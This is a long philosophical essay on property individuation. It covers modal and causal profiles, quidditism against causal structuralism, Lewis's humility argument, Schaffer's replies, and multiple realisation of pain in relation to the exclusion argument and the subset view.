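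Other philosophers distinguish being triangular from being trilateral by adding impossible worlds, including some where a figure has three sides and four angles. This gives the two properties different functions from worlds to extensions, but it gives up the modal view, since both properties still necessitate exactly the same things. They differ only at worlds that have no bearing on what is necessary.

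A more modest reply limits the modal view to sparse properties. Bassford (2024), in *Essence and Modality*, discusses a similar move in a dispute about the essences of objects. In 1994, Kit Fine objected to the idea that a thing's essence consists of the properties it must have to exist. If Socrates exists, he must belong to the set whose only member is Socrates, and he must be such that 2 + 2 = 4. Neither fact seems to be part of what Socrates is. Some philosophers responded by counting only sparse properties as essential.

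Bassford argues that this is still too broad, because some sparse properties that a thing must have are not part of what it is. That objection matters less for the individuation of properties than for theories of essence. Being such that 2 + 2 = 4 is in the profile of every property, so it can't make two profiles differ, but including it is harmless. The triangle case is more serious. If only the properties of fundamental physics are sparse, then being triangular and being trilateral are both excluded. But Bassford also describes a broader conception, favoured by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, on which properties that feature in other sciences are sparse too. Chemists describe some molecules as triangular, so the case may well remain on that conception.

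### Laws, consequence and incompatibility

Wilfrid Sellars tied predicates to what is possible well before David Lewis and Stalnaker, but he began with laws. In *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them* (1948), he responded to C. I. Lewis, who had distinguished the claim that every existing thing with property φ also has ψ from the claim that every thinkable thing with φ must have ψ. C. I. Lewis thought the second claim holds only when having φ logically entails having ψ. Sellars denied that laws of nature are true by logic or definition, but he took them to hold throughout a whole family of possible worlds. On this view, each basic predicate of a language differs from the others in the role it plays in these laws.

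Sellars held that the family must leave out some combinations that arithmetic would allow. A simple case makes it easier to see why. Suppose that three things stand in a row, and each is either green or red. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. If the family contains all eight, then swapping green and red throughout gives back the same eight, and nothing about what is possible distinguishes the colours. Now add a law that whatever stands immediately to the right of a green thing is red. Only five patterns are left:

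GRG, GRR, RGR, RRG, RRR

Two red things can now stand side by side, but two green things cannot, so the colours have different roles. A law that neighbours always differ in colour would not give them different roles, because only GRG and RGR would remain, and swapping the colours would again make no difference.

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a general claim about concepts. He says that "every empirical descriptive concept has modal consequences" (quoted in *From Empiricism to Expressivism*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). For instance, someone is right to call a wire copper only if the wire would conduct electricity if connected to a battery. Whether the word "copper" applies therefore depends partly on what would happen in situations that may never arise.

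For Brandom, the content of a concept lies in its relations of consequence and incompatibility. Being copper entails being an electrical conductor and rules out being an electrical insulator. A wire cannot be both copper and an insulator, though a person can call it both and ought not to. Brandom takes the fact about the wire and the norm for the person to be two forms of the same content, so his theory of concepts is also a theory of properties. Someone who thinks our concepts may fit the world badly will want an argument for that step.

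Brandom also defined consequence in terms of incompatibility. Being a mammal follows from being a dog because everything incompatible with being a mammal, such as being a fish, is also incompatible with being a dog. If there are negative properties, this is equivalent to the definition of necessitation above. Being a mammal precludes not being a mammal, so if being a dog precludes everything that being a mammal precludes, it precludes not being a mammal and therefore necessitates being one. Preclusion can thus serve as the single basic relation just as well as necessitation can.

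The copper example depends on a law of nature, so it matters which kind of necessity a modal profile covers. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being accelerated, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. As far as physicists know, the two are always equal. If the profile covers whatever the laws of nature require, then having an inertial mass of one kilogram and having a gravitational mass of one kilogram have the same profile and count as one property. If it covers only what is metaphysically necessary, and the laws could have been different, they count as two. Shoemaker took the laws to be necessary, so he could not separate the two properties by appealing to different possible laws.

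### Why red excludes green

Logic alone does not explain every case in which one property excludes another. "This is red and not red" is a contradiction, but "this is red and green all over" does not have the form of one. Red and green are contraries, which means that nothing can be both all over but things can be neither. Translating "red precludes green" into "red necessitates not being green" restates the exclusion without explaining it.

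The philosopher David Armstrong tried to explain such exclusions without any special necessity in the world. An eight-kilogram block has a part that weighs six kilograms. Elder (2001), in *Can Contrariety be Reduced to Contradiction?*, reports Armstrong's view that weighing eight kilograms and weighing six exclude each other only because a whole cannot be any of its proper parts. If so, one can believe in properties and still think that the world contains no necessity beyond trivial truths of this kind.

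Elder replies that Armstrong's argument fails for colours and other contraries. A scarlet surface is not a green one with something added. A defender of Armstrong might describe colours by how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects, since amounts of light, like weights, have smaller amounts as parts. That would at least require a theory of colour, and it would not cover every other pair of contraries. Elder concludes that anyone who thinks properties really exist in the world must think that necessity does too.

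This supports the modal view's assumption that exclusions are as real as the properties themselves. The claim that exclusions make each property the one it is goes further. Weighing six kilograms and weighing eight kilograms each exclude every other weight. The two lists of excluded weights differ only in that each omits the weight it belongs to, so exclusions between weights alone do not explain why one is heavier.

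### Potentialities

Barbara Vetter's theory fits the strong reading of "makes possible", on which properties explain possibilities. A glass can break because it is fragile, and Vetter calls properties of this kind potentialities. In Vetter's view, everything that is possible is possible because something has a potentiality for it, perhaps through a series of further potentialities. For example, a newborn baby does not have the ability to play the violin but has a potentiality to acquire it. The theory therefore does not need other possible worlds to explain possibility.

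McKitrick (2020), in *Potentialities as Properties*, argues that Vetter's claims about potentialities are incompatible with the major theories of what properties are. One of these is class nominalism, on which a property is the class of things that have it. If fragility were the class of all actual and possible fragile things, it would presuppose possibilities and so could hardly explain them. McKitrick thinks a modified account might fit immanent realism, on which shared properties exist only in the things that have them. It might also fit a theory on which each thing has its own particular properties, so that this poppy's redness is a different item from that one's.

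Allen (2016), in *From Possibility to Properties?*, compares theories that begin with possible things, as Lewis's does, with theories that begin with actual powers. The powers theories look simpler at first because they need only what actually exists. Allen argues that they lose this advantage once their defenders extend them from causal to metaphysical necessity. This extension would be hard because, although a glass's fragility explains why it could break, no power in an actual thing obviously explains why there could have been quite different fundamental properties.

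Vetter's order of explanation is also hard to combine with the view that modal relations fix what a property is. Livanios (2025), in *Dispositionalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Pure Powers*, examines a version on which each power contains a "blueprint", a list of what it would do in all possible circumstances, and this list determines which power it is. If charge is such a power, then even in a world where it is the only property that anything has, its blueprint lists how it would interact with mass. Livanios argues that charge cannot be what makes mass possible in that world, because its relation to mass is part of its own essence, and nothing can ground part of its own essence. No other power exists there that could make mass possible.

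One reply is that charge could not exist alone, because powers necessarily come as a package. Neil Williams had argued for such a package to explain how different powers act together. Livanios answers that this explanation gives no reason to rule out a world with only one power, where nothing needs coordinating. But anyone who thinks a power is defined by its relations to other powers has a separate reason to doubt that it could exist without them. The argument is therefore strongest against people who think powers are defined by their relations to one another but can exist alone.

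### When a causal profile belongs to a modal one

A property's causal profile and its modal profile may contain different facts. Being scarlet necessitates being red without causing it, and if the laws of nature could have been different, negative charge causes repulsion without necessitating it.

Causal structuralists link a property's causal profile to its modal profile, because they hold that nothing could be negatively charged and lack the conditional power to repel other negative charges. If having a conditional power counts as a property, as Meyer's defence of modal definitions would allow, then being negatively charged necessitates having that power. In that case, every conditional power that a property confers is part of its modal profile.

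It is less clear that a causal structuralist must also accept that properties with the same modal profile are identical. Suppose that P confers a conditional power K and Q does not. P then necessitates having K. If something could have Q and lack K, the two properties have different modal profiles. But perhaps anything with Q must have K for some other reason. For example, suppose that being triangular confers the power to ring a corner-counting machine's bell, and being trilateral does not. Every trilateral figure still has that power, because it is also triangular. The two properties then have different causal profiles but the same modal profile.

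Therefore, if conferring a power just means necessitating it, a causal structuralist has to accept the modal test for properties that differ in the powers they confer. If it also means explaining why a thing has the power, properties with the same modal profile can have different causal profiles. Backward-looking features may also distinguish such properties, since whatever makes a figure triangular also makes it trilateral, but perhaps only by giving it three angles.

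Eagle (2009), in *Causal Structuralism, Dispositional Actualism, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, argues that causal structuralism, the view that properties are individuated by their causal roles, is inconsistent with the claim that those roles explain natural necessity. Eagle recommends giving up the explanatory claim and finds causal structuralism attractive without it.

Lewis accepted the modal test but rejected causal structuralism. He identified a property with the set of its possible bearers. He also thought that distinct things can be recombined freely from world to world, so in some worlds negatively charged things do not repel each other. For Lewis, then, the modal profile of negative charge does not include its power to repel.

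## The view that a property could have had a different causal role

Lewis thought that negative charges might not have repelled each other because he accepted a principle of recombination. According to this principle, copies of parts of any possible worlds can be put together in any arrangement to form another possible world. Hawthorne quotes Lewis's example of how this applies to the laws of nature. People eat bread and people starve, so both are possible. There is therefore a possible world where a copy of an episode of starving comes right after a copy of an episode of bread-eating, and in that world bread does not nourish. Lewis thought that more serious laws, or at least those that limit what can exist in different places, could fail in the same way.

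The principle goes back to Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things. Sider (2018), in *Crash course on natural necessity*, points out that almost everyone accepts some version of it. For example, if there could be a golden mountain, and there could be a silver asteroid, then surely there could be both. Philosophers disagree about how far the principle extends.

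Lewis admitted that opponents might accuse him of begging the question, and they have a point. A perfect copy of a slice of bread has the same intrinsic properties as the original. If those properties have their powers necessarily, as structuralists think, the copy would nourish anyone who ate it, and Lewis's arrangement would be impossible.

### Imagining different laws

If so, the arrangement only seems possible, and Shoemaker explains this in the same way as the apparent possibility that gold is not an element. People are really imagining someone who chews something that looks and tastes like bread, and then wastes away. A stage magician or a film studio could create that appearance, but that wouldn't show that the stuff was bread. A chemist who doesn't know the laws may also say that strychnine might be harmless, but this means only that nothing the chemist knows rules it out.

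In *Quiddistic Knowledge*, Schaffer (2005) objects that this explanation works for water but not for charge. Water is identical with H₂O, and nothing could fail to be identical with itself, so people who seem to imagine water without hydrogen must be imagining something else. The law that like charges repel governs charge but is not identical with it. Schaffer compares the structuralist to someone who insists that talking donkeys are impossible and that anyone who seems to imagine one is really imagining a donkey-like animal. Without an independent reason to suspect a mistake, we should take people to be imagining what they think they are. Structuralists will answer that obeying the law is part of what charge is, but that is the claim in dispute.

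Schaffer also doubts that structuralists are entitled to talk about a world that looks like ours but has different laws. If each property's definition includes all the laws, a world without charge has no mass or force either. If those laws also cover mental properties, the world has no perceiving or believing, so nobody there could mistake anything for charge. Structuralists can avoid this by including only laws that don't cover mental properties, which some might want to do anyway.

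The most constructive part of Schaffer's case concerns statements about what would have happened. Suppose a box is empty, and someone says that if two electrons had been in it, they would have repelled each other. If the laws are deterministic, the actual past ruled out any electrons being there. On Lewis's theory, we consider a world whose past is just like ours until a small miracle makes two electrons swerve into the box. They have the charge and mass that electrons actually have, but the laws there differ slightly from ours, so structuralists have to say that there is no such world.

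Structuralists could instead suppose that the universe began differently, so that the actual laws brought the electrons to the box. Schaffer found it implausible that the beginning of the universe should depend on what is in a box today. But in a deterministic universe any difference in the present requires a difference in the past or in the laws, so both theories have an odd consequence. Structuralists could also look for a theory of conditionals with impossible "if" clauses. Schaffer dismissed this as wishful thinking because no adequate theory existed, but the impossible worlds that some philosophers use to distinguish triangularity from trilaterality might help to supply one.

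Quidditists have to explain why we say that like charges *must* repel. Schaffer replies that "must" often covers only some possible worlds. "One must eat with a fork" is true if we consider only worlds with our table manners. In the same way, like charges must repel if we consider only worlds with our laws. This seems a good account of how people use the word, and it removes one apparent advantage of structuralism.

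### Armstrong's categorical properties

If charge could have behaved differently, something other than charge has to explain why it behaves as it does. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens. Armstrong thought that laws must be more than regularities. In one of Sider's examples, it may be true that every solid lump of gold weighs less than a million pounds, and that every solid lump of uranium-235 does too. Both statements describe a regularity, but only the one about uranium looks like a law.

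Armstrong therefore took a law to be a relation between properties. If it is a law that everything with F has G, then F necessitates G, written N(F, G). Whenever N(F, G) holds, everything with F also has G, but everything with F can have G without N(F, G) holding, because some regularities are accidents. Despite its name, necessitation is contingent, so F might not have necessitated G.

On this view, properties are categorical, meaning that their own nature does not settle what they do. *The Essence of Dispositional Essentialism* (2012) treats Armstrong's account, in which laws are relations between properties, as the standard form of the view, and says that these relations "tell categorical properties what to do". A sugar lump dissolves in tea because of its molecular structure and the laws of nature. Under other laws, a lump with the same structure might not dissolve.

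Lewis rejected Armstrong's account of laws because it conflicts with recombination. If a law is a separate relation N between properties F and G, there should be a world where N(F, G) holds and some F is not G. Armstrong has to rule this out, and Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not explain how. Someone who wants categorical properties and free recombination will therefore find Lewis's account easier to accept, but on that account laws only summarise what happens.

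Chris Swoyer thought Armstrong's laws were a cosmic coincidence. If nothing in the nature of pressure and temperature connects them, heating a sealed container of gas might just as well have lowered the pressure. Sider, in *Quidditism vs causal essentialism*, asks how it would help to call the laws metaphysically necessary. One can still ask why the world contains pressure and temperature rather than another pair of properties that obey a different law.

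### A plenitude of lawbooks

Lewis's principle also has the advantage of giving a simple, general account of which possible worlds there are. Hawthorne agrees that it would be a pity to give this up without a replacement, and offers structuralists one. On this "structural combinatorialism", every logically consistent Ramsified lawbook describes a set of properties that could have existed. A lawbook might have one law, by which one property necessitates another. A longer one might have a chain of three properties, or a chain with a branch. All of these are consistent, so each describes possible properties, from which one can then build possible worlds.

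One consistent set of laws includes a property much like negative charge, except that things with it attract each other. Structuralists can therefore accept a world with this pattern of behaviour, though they do not count the property as negative charge. Their principle and Lewis's may allow many of the same patterns, but on Lewis's the same property can also occur in different patterns.

Hawthorne's replacement weakens the argument from elegance. It does not help with the case of the electrons in the box, because Lewis's theory of conditionals requires our own charge to exist under slightly different laws.

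Schaffer also objects that structuralists leave almost nothing in the actual world to recombine. If the laws are deterministic and the essence of each effect includes its cause, then everything traces back to the Big Bang, and nothing could have existed without all the rest. This seems to go too far, because structuralists connect properties with one another but can still allow that a particular coffee mug could have existed without its actual causes. The universe could have begun with the same properties in a different arrangement. Schaffer grants that this might allow some recombination, but suspects it would be much less than seems possible.

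### Charge and mass trading roles

If properties can come apart from their roles, two of them should be able to trade. Lewis thought that there is a world in which charge does everything that mass does here, and mass does everything that charge does here. *Three Arguments For Humility* explains that such a swap has two parts, with the help of a world that contains only the properties A and B. To exchange them, one has to exchange both their places and their roles in the laws:

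World 1: A occurs, then B occurs. Law: A causes B.

World 2: B occurs, then A occurs. Law: B causes A.

If only the law changed, World 2 would have A before B and a law that B causes A, so the pattern of events would no longer fit the law in the same way. If the law and the order of events both change, the two worlds have the same structure and differ only in which property fills which place. Swapping charge and mass does the same thing on a much larger scale. The inhabitants of the swapped world would have the same textbooks as we do and get the same results from every experiment.

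Robert Black found this view unintelligible. In a passage that Sider quotes, Black considers a world where a quark colour and a quark flavour have swapped roles. Quark colours and flavours are properties of the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and are unrelated to sight or taste. Black thinks that being a certain colour or flavour is nothing more than playing its role, so the swap would make no real difference. Alexander Bird similarly described a world where charge and mass have swapped roles as the actual world plus a decision to exchange the names "charge" and "mass", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quiddistically Different Worlds, Irremediable Ignorance, and Regress of Powers*.

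Black denies that this is just an objection to differences that nobody can detect. Suppose that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Nobody could detect this, but its inhabitants would not know that they had no past. People in the swapped world, by contrast, could know every truth about their world, and they would then think of it just as we would think of ours if we knew everything. Black thinks a better comparison is with a believer in absolute space who wonders whether everything might have been ten centimetres further to the left.

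Quidditists can explain why the swap seems to make no difference. If "charge" means whatever property fills the charge role, then "like charges repel" is true in both worlds. The same descriptions in our language are then true of both, but they may still be different worlds. Black's intuition therefore has little force against someone who already believes in quiddities. But the swap also gives no reason to believe in them, because it seems possible only to someone who thinks a property can be separated from its role.

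### Powers that are essential but not the whole nature

The double-aspect view holds that a property's powers are essential to it but are not its whole nature. It keeps quiddities but implies that charge and mass could not have swapped causal roles.

| View | Could negative charge have had different powers? | Could a different property have had all the powers of negative charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's quidditism | Yes | Yes |
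| Double-aspect view | Not as regards its essential powers | Yes |
| Causal structuralism | No | No |

Hawthorne compares the double-aspect view with a common view about people. Saul Kripke could not have been a poached egg, so being human may be essential to him. But being human does not make him Kripke, since billions of others are human too. Likewise, repelling other negative charges may be essential to negative charge without being what makes it that property.

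The view also shows that a property can have a categorical nature without having its powers contingently. Shoemaker illustrates this with Robert Boyle's example of a key. A key opens a certain door only contingently, because someone could change the lock. But the key's shape may necessarily give it the power to open locks of a certain structure. Similarly, someone could hold that the inner nature of charge necessarily makes things repel each other.

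The double-aspect view may appeal to people who are uneasy about both extremes. Frank Jackson complained that if the nature of everything consists in causal relations, it is a mystery what stands in those relations. A quiddity would stand in them. Hawthorne observes that an inner nature looks like a poor explanation of what a thing does if it brings no powers with it. A double-aspect theorist can say that the inner nature does bring powers.

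But anyone persuaded by Lewis's bread example will object to the position's necessary connections, and anyone persuaded by Hawthorne's appeal to economy will object to its quiddities. Its defenders also need to explain why a certain inner nature must go with certain powers, if the nature is something more than the powers. Structuralists don't have to explain this, because they do not separate the two.

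### Whether we could know which properties there are

Shoemaker originally objected that quiddities would deprive us of ordinary knowledge. Suppose two kinds of negative charge had exactly the same powers. Every instrument would respond to both in the same way, so nobody could tell whether two electrons shared a property or had different ones. Shoemaker concluded in 1980 that if such pairs are possible, we can never know, or even have any reason to believe, that two things resemble each other by sharing a single property. If properties can also vary independently of their powers, we could not know that a thing has kept a property from one day to the next.

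One reply is that one kind of charge is a simpler hypothesis than two. Shoemaker tried to answer this with an example. If a town's water is poisonous all day, the water more plausibly contains one poison throughout than cyanide until noon and strychnine afterwards. But the single poison is a good explanation only because we assume that a poison keeps its powers. If properties and powers are independent, we cannot explain why a power stays the same by saying that the property does.

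Sider answers that quidditists use simplicity only to avoid believing in more properties than necessary, not to explain why the same properties go with the same powers. This seems right, because quidditists can add that the laws stay the same. One poison under constant laws explains the poisonous water, even if that poison would have been harmless under other laws.

#### Lewis's acceptance of ignorance

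Lewis did not try to avoid all of this ignorance. In "Ramseyan Humility", he argued that we can never know which fundamental properties fill the roles that physics describes. Suppose that physicists have finished their work and written down the true theory. Simplified to two properties, it has the form:

T(charge, mass)

The words "charge" and "mass" get their meaning from the theory. Lewis assumed that the rest of our language is rich enough to describe every possible observation, and that it picks out fundamental properties only by their roles. Replace the two names with variables, as in Hawthorne's lawbook, and the theory becomes:

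∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This is the claim that there are two properties with the roles that charge and mass have in the theory. It has the same logical consequences about observations as the original, so Lewis thought that any successful prediction supports both equally. But it is true in both our world and the swapped world, so no observation could tell us which of the two is ours. The same argument works if, instead of charge and mass swapping roles, an alien property (one that does not exist in our world) replaces charge. Leuenberger's *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* (2010) distinguishes the replacement argument from the swap. Double-aspect theorists can reject the swap, but they cannot so easily reject replacement by an alien property that has all of charge's powers.

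In *Lewis's argument for Humility*, Schwarz finds serious gaps in this reasoning. "I have a hand" and "I have something" have the same logical consequences in a language without the word "hand", but only the first guarantees that I have a limb. Two theories can therefore agree in their logical consequences while differing in what they lead us to expect. Observations can also support a theory by making it more probable, even if the theory does not imply them.

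*Three Arguments For Humility* reconstructs the argument so that it relies less on language. Suppose that people in any two worlds with the same structure have the same experiences and memories. If experience and memory are our only evidence, and knowledge requires evidence, then we cannot know which of these worlds is ours. This version avoids Schwarz's objections about logical consequence, but it works only if experience stays the same when one property replaces another.

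The conclusion did not trouble Lewis: "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" He also thought that our ignorance of fundamental properties extends to whatever they compose. If we do not know what fills the charge role, there is also something about H₂O that we do not know.

#### Schaffer's reply

Schaffer accepts quiddities but thinks that we can know them. He compares the argument for ignorance with a familiar argument about the external world. A brain in a vat could have the same experiences as someone with hands, so perhaps nobody knows that they have hands. Philosophers usually try to explain how people can know this despite that possibility, rather than declaring brains in vats impossible. Schaffer thinks that each explanation works equally well for quiddities.

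Reliabilists hold that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, so they can say that measuring instruments give us knowledge of charge, provided that nothing is in fact swapping one charge for another. People who think that we perceive external objects directly can say that we also perceive some quiddities directly, as when, in Schaffer's example, someone puts a finger in an electric socket.

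Showing that a swap is impossible would not secure our knowledge of properties either. Suppose that charge obeys the opposite of the textbook law, and that all our evidence is the product of a hoax. Structuralists think that charge could not have obeyed that opposite law, but our evidence would be the same if it did. If knowledge requires evidence that rules out every such scenario, then structuralists know no more about charge than quidditists do.

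Schaffer's reply works well against Shoemaker, who complained that we would lose ordinary knowledge, but it is less clear that it answers Lewis. Even if an experimenter knows that two electrons share a property, Lewis can ask which property it is. The reply "the occupant of the role, whatever that is" would be true, but Lewis thought it did not answer the question. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* defends a demanding sense of "identify", in which we cannot identify the property, against Ann Whittle's more lenient one.

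Hawthorne shows why this remaining ignorance may not matter much. A community could be in our situation, with a man just like Saul Kripke whom they call "Saul Kripke", but be talking about someone else. Nothing in our way of referring to Kripke rules this out, but plenty of people know him in the ordinary sense. Perhaps we know charge in the same way. Schaffer adds that Lewis had no reason to treat the most demanding standard for knowledge as the right one, since Lewis argued elsewhere that the standards vary with the conversation.

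#### Undetectable differences without quiddities

Hawthorne doubts that structuralism would protect our knowledge, even if doing so were a good reason to accept it. Two kinds of negative charge might behave exactly alike except in how they would interact with a property P that nothing ever has. Their full causal profiles differ, so a structuralist has to count them as two properties. But since P never occurs, no experiment could reveal the difference. By Shoemaker's standard, nobody could know whether the electrons in a laboratory all have the same kind of charge.

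In another version, each kind of charge produces its own side effect, which affects no instrument. Structuralists can reply that believing in one kind of charge is simpler, but quidditists can say the same about their own undetectable pairs. The knowledge argument therefore gives little reason to prefer structuralism.

### Experience and the inner nature of properties

Some philosophers think we have direct evidence of at least one kind of quiddity. Pain makes people withdraw their hands from fires and take aspirin, but how it feels seems to be something more than its causal role. Russell held that physics does not describe intrinsic qualities, but that introspection reveals those of our own perceptions. If so, the fact that science does not describe quiddities is no reason to deny them, because we know some of them through introspection.

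One can develop this into an argument using zombies, imaginary creatures that have states with the same causal roles as ours but no experiences. A zombie with its hand in a fire would shout and pull away, and it would even believe that it was in pain. If zombies are possible, something could have pain's entire causal profile without being pain. On one account, zombies differ from us in which quiddities fill these roles. Quidditists and double-aspect theorists can accept this, but structuralists cannot.

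Hawthorne replies on their behalf with another swap. Suppose he is in pain, and God replaces the quiddity that underlies the pain with a different one, leaving every causal role unchanged. He would still believe he was in pain, since whatever now filled the role would have the same effects on his beliefs. The pain may have gone without his noticing, or he may still be in pain because pain never depended on the quiddity. Hawthorne thinks it is far from clear which is right.

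The reply shows how odd it would be for pain to depend on a quiddity, since a person's pain could vanish without their noticing. But people who believe that zombies are possible have already accepted something similar, because a zombie is mistaken about its own pain, so the reply is unlikely to change their minds. It is more useful to someone undecided who had assumed that introspection can detect a quiddity.

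The argument from experience also conflicts with Lewis's argument for ignorance. *Three Arguments For Humility* points out that if the character of experience depended on which properties filled the fundamental roles, a swap could change what people experience. Their actual experiences would then be evidence against the swapped world. Majeed (2020), in *Ramseyan humility*, examines an exception that Lewis noted. If every fundamental property were a quality of experience, and having an experience were enough to know which quality it is, we could identify fundamental properties. This would require the smallest particles to have experience, or something like it.

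It would also be awkward for the zombie argument if every quiddity had an experiential character. As Hawthorne notes, exchanging quiddities could then replace one experience with another, but it could not remove experience altogether. Lewis did not need quiddities to have an experiential character, because he thought of pain as the state that fills a certain causal role and believed in quiddities mainly because of recombination.

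## Role properties, realisers and the subset view

Lewis imagined a Martian whose pain has a different physical basis from ours. Human pain depends on activity in the nervous system, which philosophers usually call "C-fibre firing" without worrying whether the neuroscience is right. The Martian's pain depends on small cavities in its feet. Injury inflates these cavities, just as it makes our C-fibres fire, and the Martian then pulls away, groans and wants relief.

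If the Martian is in pain, "pain" could name a role property that humans and Martians share. It could instead name the state that fills the role, in which case human pain and Martian pain are different properties. Or it could name a shared property that has only the powers that C-fibre firing and cavity inflation have in common.

### Pain as a shared role

In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), a reprint of the 1967 paper, explains the idea with a machine table. For each combination of state and input, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and output. In the table for a turnstile, a coin unlocks a locked turnstile and a push does nothing. When the turnstile is unlocked, a push turns the bar and locks it again, and another coin does nothing. The table does not specify the mechanism,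 so a turnstile with a spring and one with an electromagnet can both be in the locked state.

An organism that can feel pain would have a far longer table, with something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. On Putnam's hypothesis, it is in pain when its sensors deliver inputs of a certain kind, which normally signal damage and which it strongly prefers to avoid. Putnam added that no part of the organism may have such a table by itself, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. The hypothesis is neutral about what the organism is made of, so even a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could fit the table.

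Putnam's opponents thought that pain is a brain state. For this to be true, there must be a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But his opponents thought that every psychological state is a brain state, so one exception would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one state, such as hunger, has different physical bases in mammals and octopuses.

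He also thought that shared functional states were easier to find, because we would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped trying once it had drunk enough. Thirsty animals are therefore likely to share a role, but partly because we use that role to decide which animals are thirsty. This gives less reason to think that the role is all there is to thirst.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. He accepted that each individual pain is a physical event, but denied that pains form a physical kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction between individuals and types with the string "1 1 2", which contains three numerals but only two types of numeral. Each pain could be a physical event even if pains in different species belonged to different physical types. A law about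 pain would then correspond to a statement about a long list of unrelated physical states joined by "or". Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to be a kind in any physical science.

### Pain as whatever fills the role

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, argued instead that "pain" names the state that occupies the pain role. If scientists find that C-fibre firing occupies that role in humans, human pain is C-fibre firing. By the same reasoning, if cavity inflation occupies it in Martians, Martian pain is cavity inflation. We use the role to identify which state to call "pain", but another state could have filled it.

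In 1969, Lewis compared the realisation of mental states to a lottery. As *Multiple Realizability* recounts, "The winning lottery number is 03" and "The winning lottery number is 61" do not conflict if they are about different weeks. Likewise, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Later philosophers found a similar pattern in physics. Temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but a vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules.

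For Lewis, the relevant role is the one a state typically has in a population, so he allows for a madman whose pain has bizarre causes and effects. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the pain role in most humans, although it does not fill that role in him. It is harder to see why he is in pain if the relevant role is the one a state has in the individual, as on Putnam's hypothesis.

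Lewis also warns against finding too many differences between realisers. Suppose two calculators of the same design each have two registers and a switch that selects which one holds the carried number. If the switches are in different positions, one machine carries a seventeen in register A and the other in register B. Lewis would not call this two realisations, because in both machines the number is in whichever register the switch selects. Some differences in where a system stores something therefore disappear when we describe a larger part of the system.

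Everyone in pain shares what Lewis calls the property of being in pain, which is the property of being in whatever state fills the pain role for one's kind. But Lewis denies that this property fills the role, because he thinks it causes nothing. Similarly, if someone fries meat in Footscray, the frying cooks it, and it would be absurd to say that the meat cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. Since Lewis thinks pain causes things, he gives the name "pain" to the realiser. He and the role functionalists can agree about which properties exist and disagree only about which one deserves the name.

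### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed a similar worry into a general argument that higher-level properties have nothing left to cause. Wilson (2024) illustrates it with thirst in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*. Suppose Anna's thirst depends on a brain state P, and she reaches for a glass of water. Her reaching is a physical event, and physical events have sufficient physical causes, so P presumably caused it. If her thirst is distinct from P and also caused the reaching, then the reaching has two sufficient causes, as when two children's rocks hit a window at the same moment and break it. It is hard to believe that this happens every time a thirsty person reaches for a drink.

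The same problem arises if Anna's thirst causes only a wish to drink. The wish depends on another brain state, P*. If P causes P*, and P* guarantees the wish, then P seems to have produced the wish as well.

Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, presents the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
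- Mental events cause things, including physical things, and sometimes do so because of their mental properties.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- An effect with several sufficient causes, none of which causes another, is overdetermined, like the breaking of the window.
- The effects of mental causes are not routinely overdetermined.

Kim rejects the first claim and identifies mental properties with physical ones. Lewis's account avoids the problem in the same way, since if human pain is C-fibre firing, the two don't compete. People who reject the second claim think that mental properties cause nothing. Strong emergentists reject the third because they think some higher-level properties have fundamentally new powers. But someone who wants thirst to be a distinct property, and thinks physics leaves no gaps for new powers, will probably have to reject the fourth. They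 then need to explain how thirst and P can both be sufficient causes without being like the two rocks.

### Working the subset view with sets

Shoemaker and Wilson explain realisation in terms of subsets. Gibb quotes Shoemaker's definition, on which property Y realises property X if the same object has both and X's forward-looking causal features are a proper subset of Y's. Since these features correspond to conditional powers, each realiser gives a thing all the powers that the realised property gives, and at least one more.

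Let R1 be C-fibre firing, R2 cavity inflation, and M pain. Suppose that only four powers matter:

| Power | R1 | R2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. To make the creature pull away from what hurts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. To make it want relief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. To move the needle of a voltmeter attached to a nerve | Yes | No | No |
| 4. To press against the inside of a tight boot | No | Yes | No |

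R1 gives its bearer the causal powers {1, 2, 3}, R2 gives {1, 2, 4}, and M gives {1, 2}. M's powers are a proper subset of R1's and of R2's, so on the subset view both R1 and R2 realise M.

According to Shoemaker's causal criterion, properties are identical if and only if they give the same conditional powers. M differs from R1 because it does not give power 3, and from R2 because it does not give power 4. R1 and R2 also differ from each other. But M gives powers 1 and 2 in both humans and Martians, so it is the same property in both despite their different realisers, whereas on Lewis's account pain is one property in humans and another in Martians.

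A new species whose realiser R3 gives {1, 2, 5} could also have M, but one whose realiser gives only {1, 5} could not, even if its behaviour made us want to say that it was in pain. We could say that the second species shares a thinner property that gives only {1}, but that property would not be M.

The elasticity example in *The Identity Theory* also shows why the criterion has to compare complete sets of powers. Elasticity depends on polymer chains in a rubber band and on a lattice of atoms in a metal rod. Suppose properties are identical whenever they confer the same causal role, and the polymer chains and the lattice both confer the role of elasticity. Then elasticity is identical both to having polymer chains and to having a lattice, so having polymer chains is having a lattice, which is false. On the subset view, the role of elasticity is only part of what each structure contributes,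 so neither structure has the same profile as elasticity and the false conclusion does not follow.

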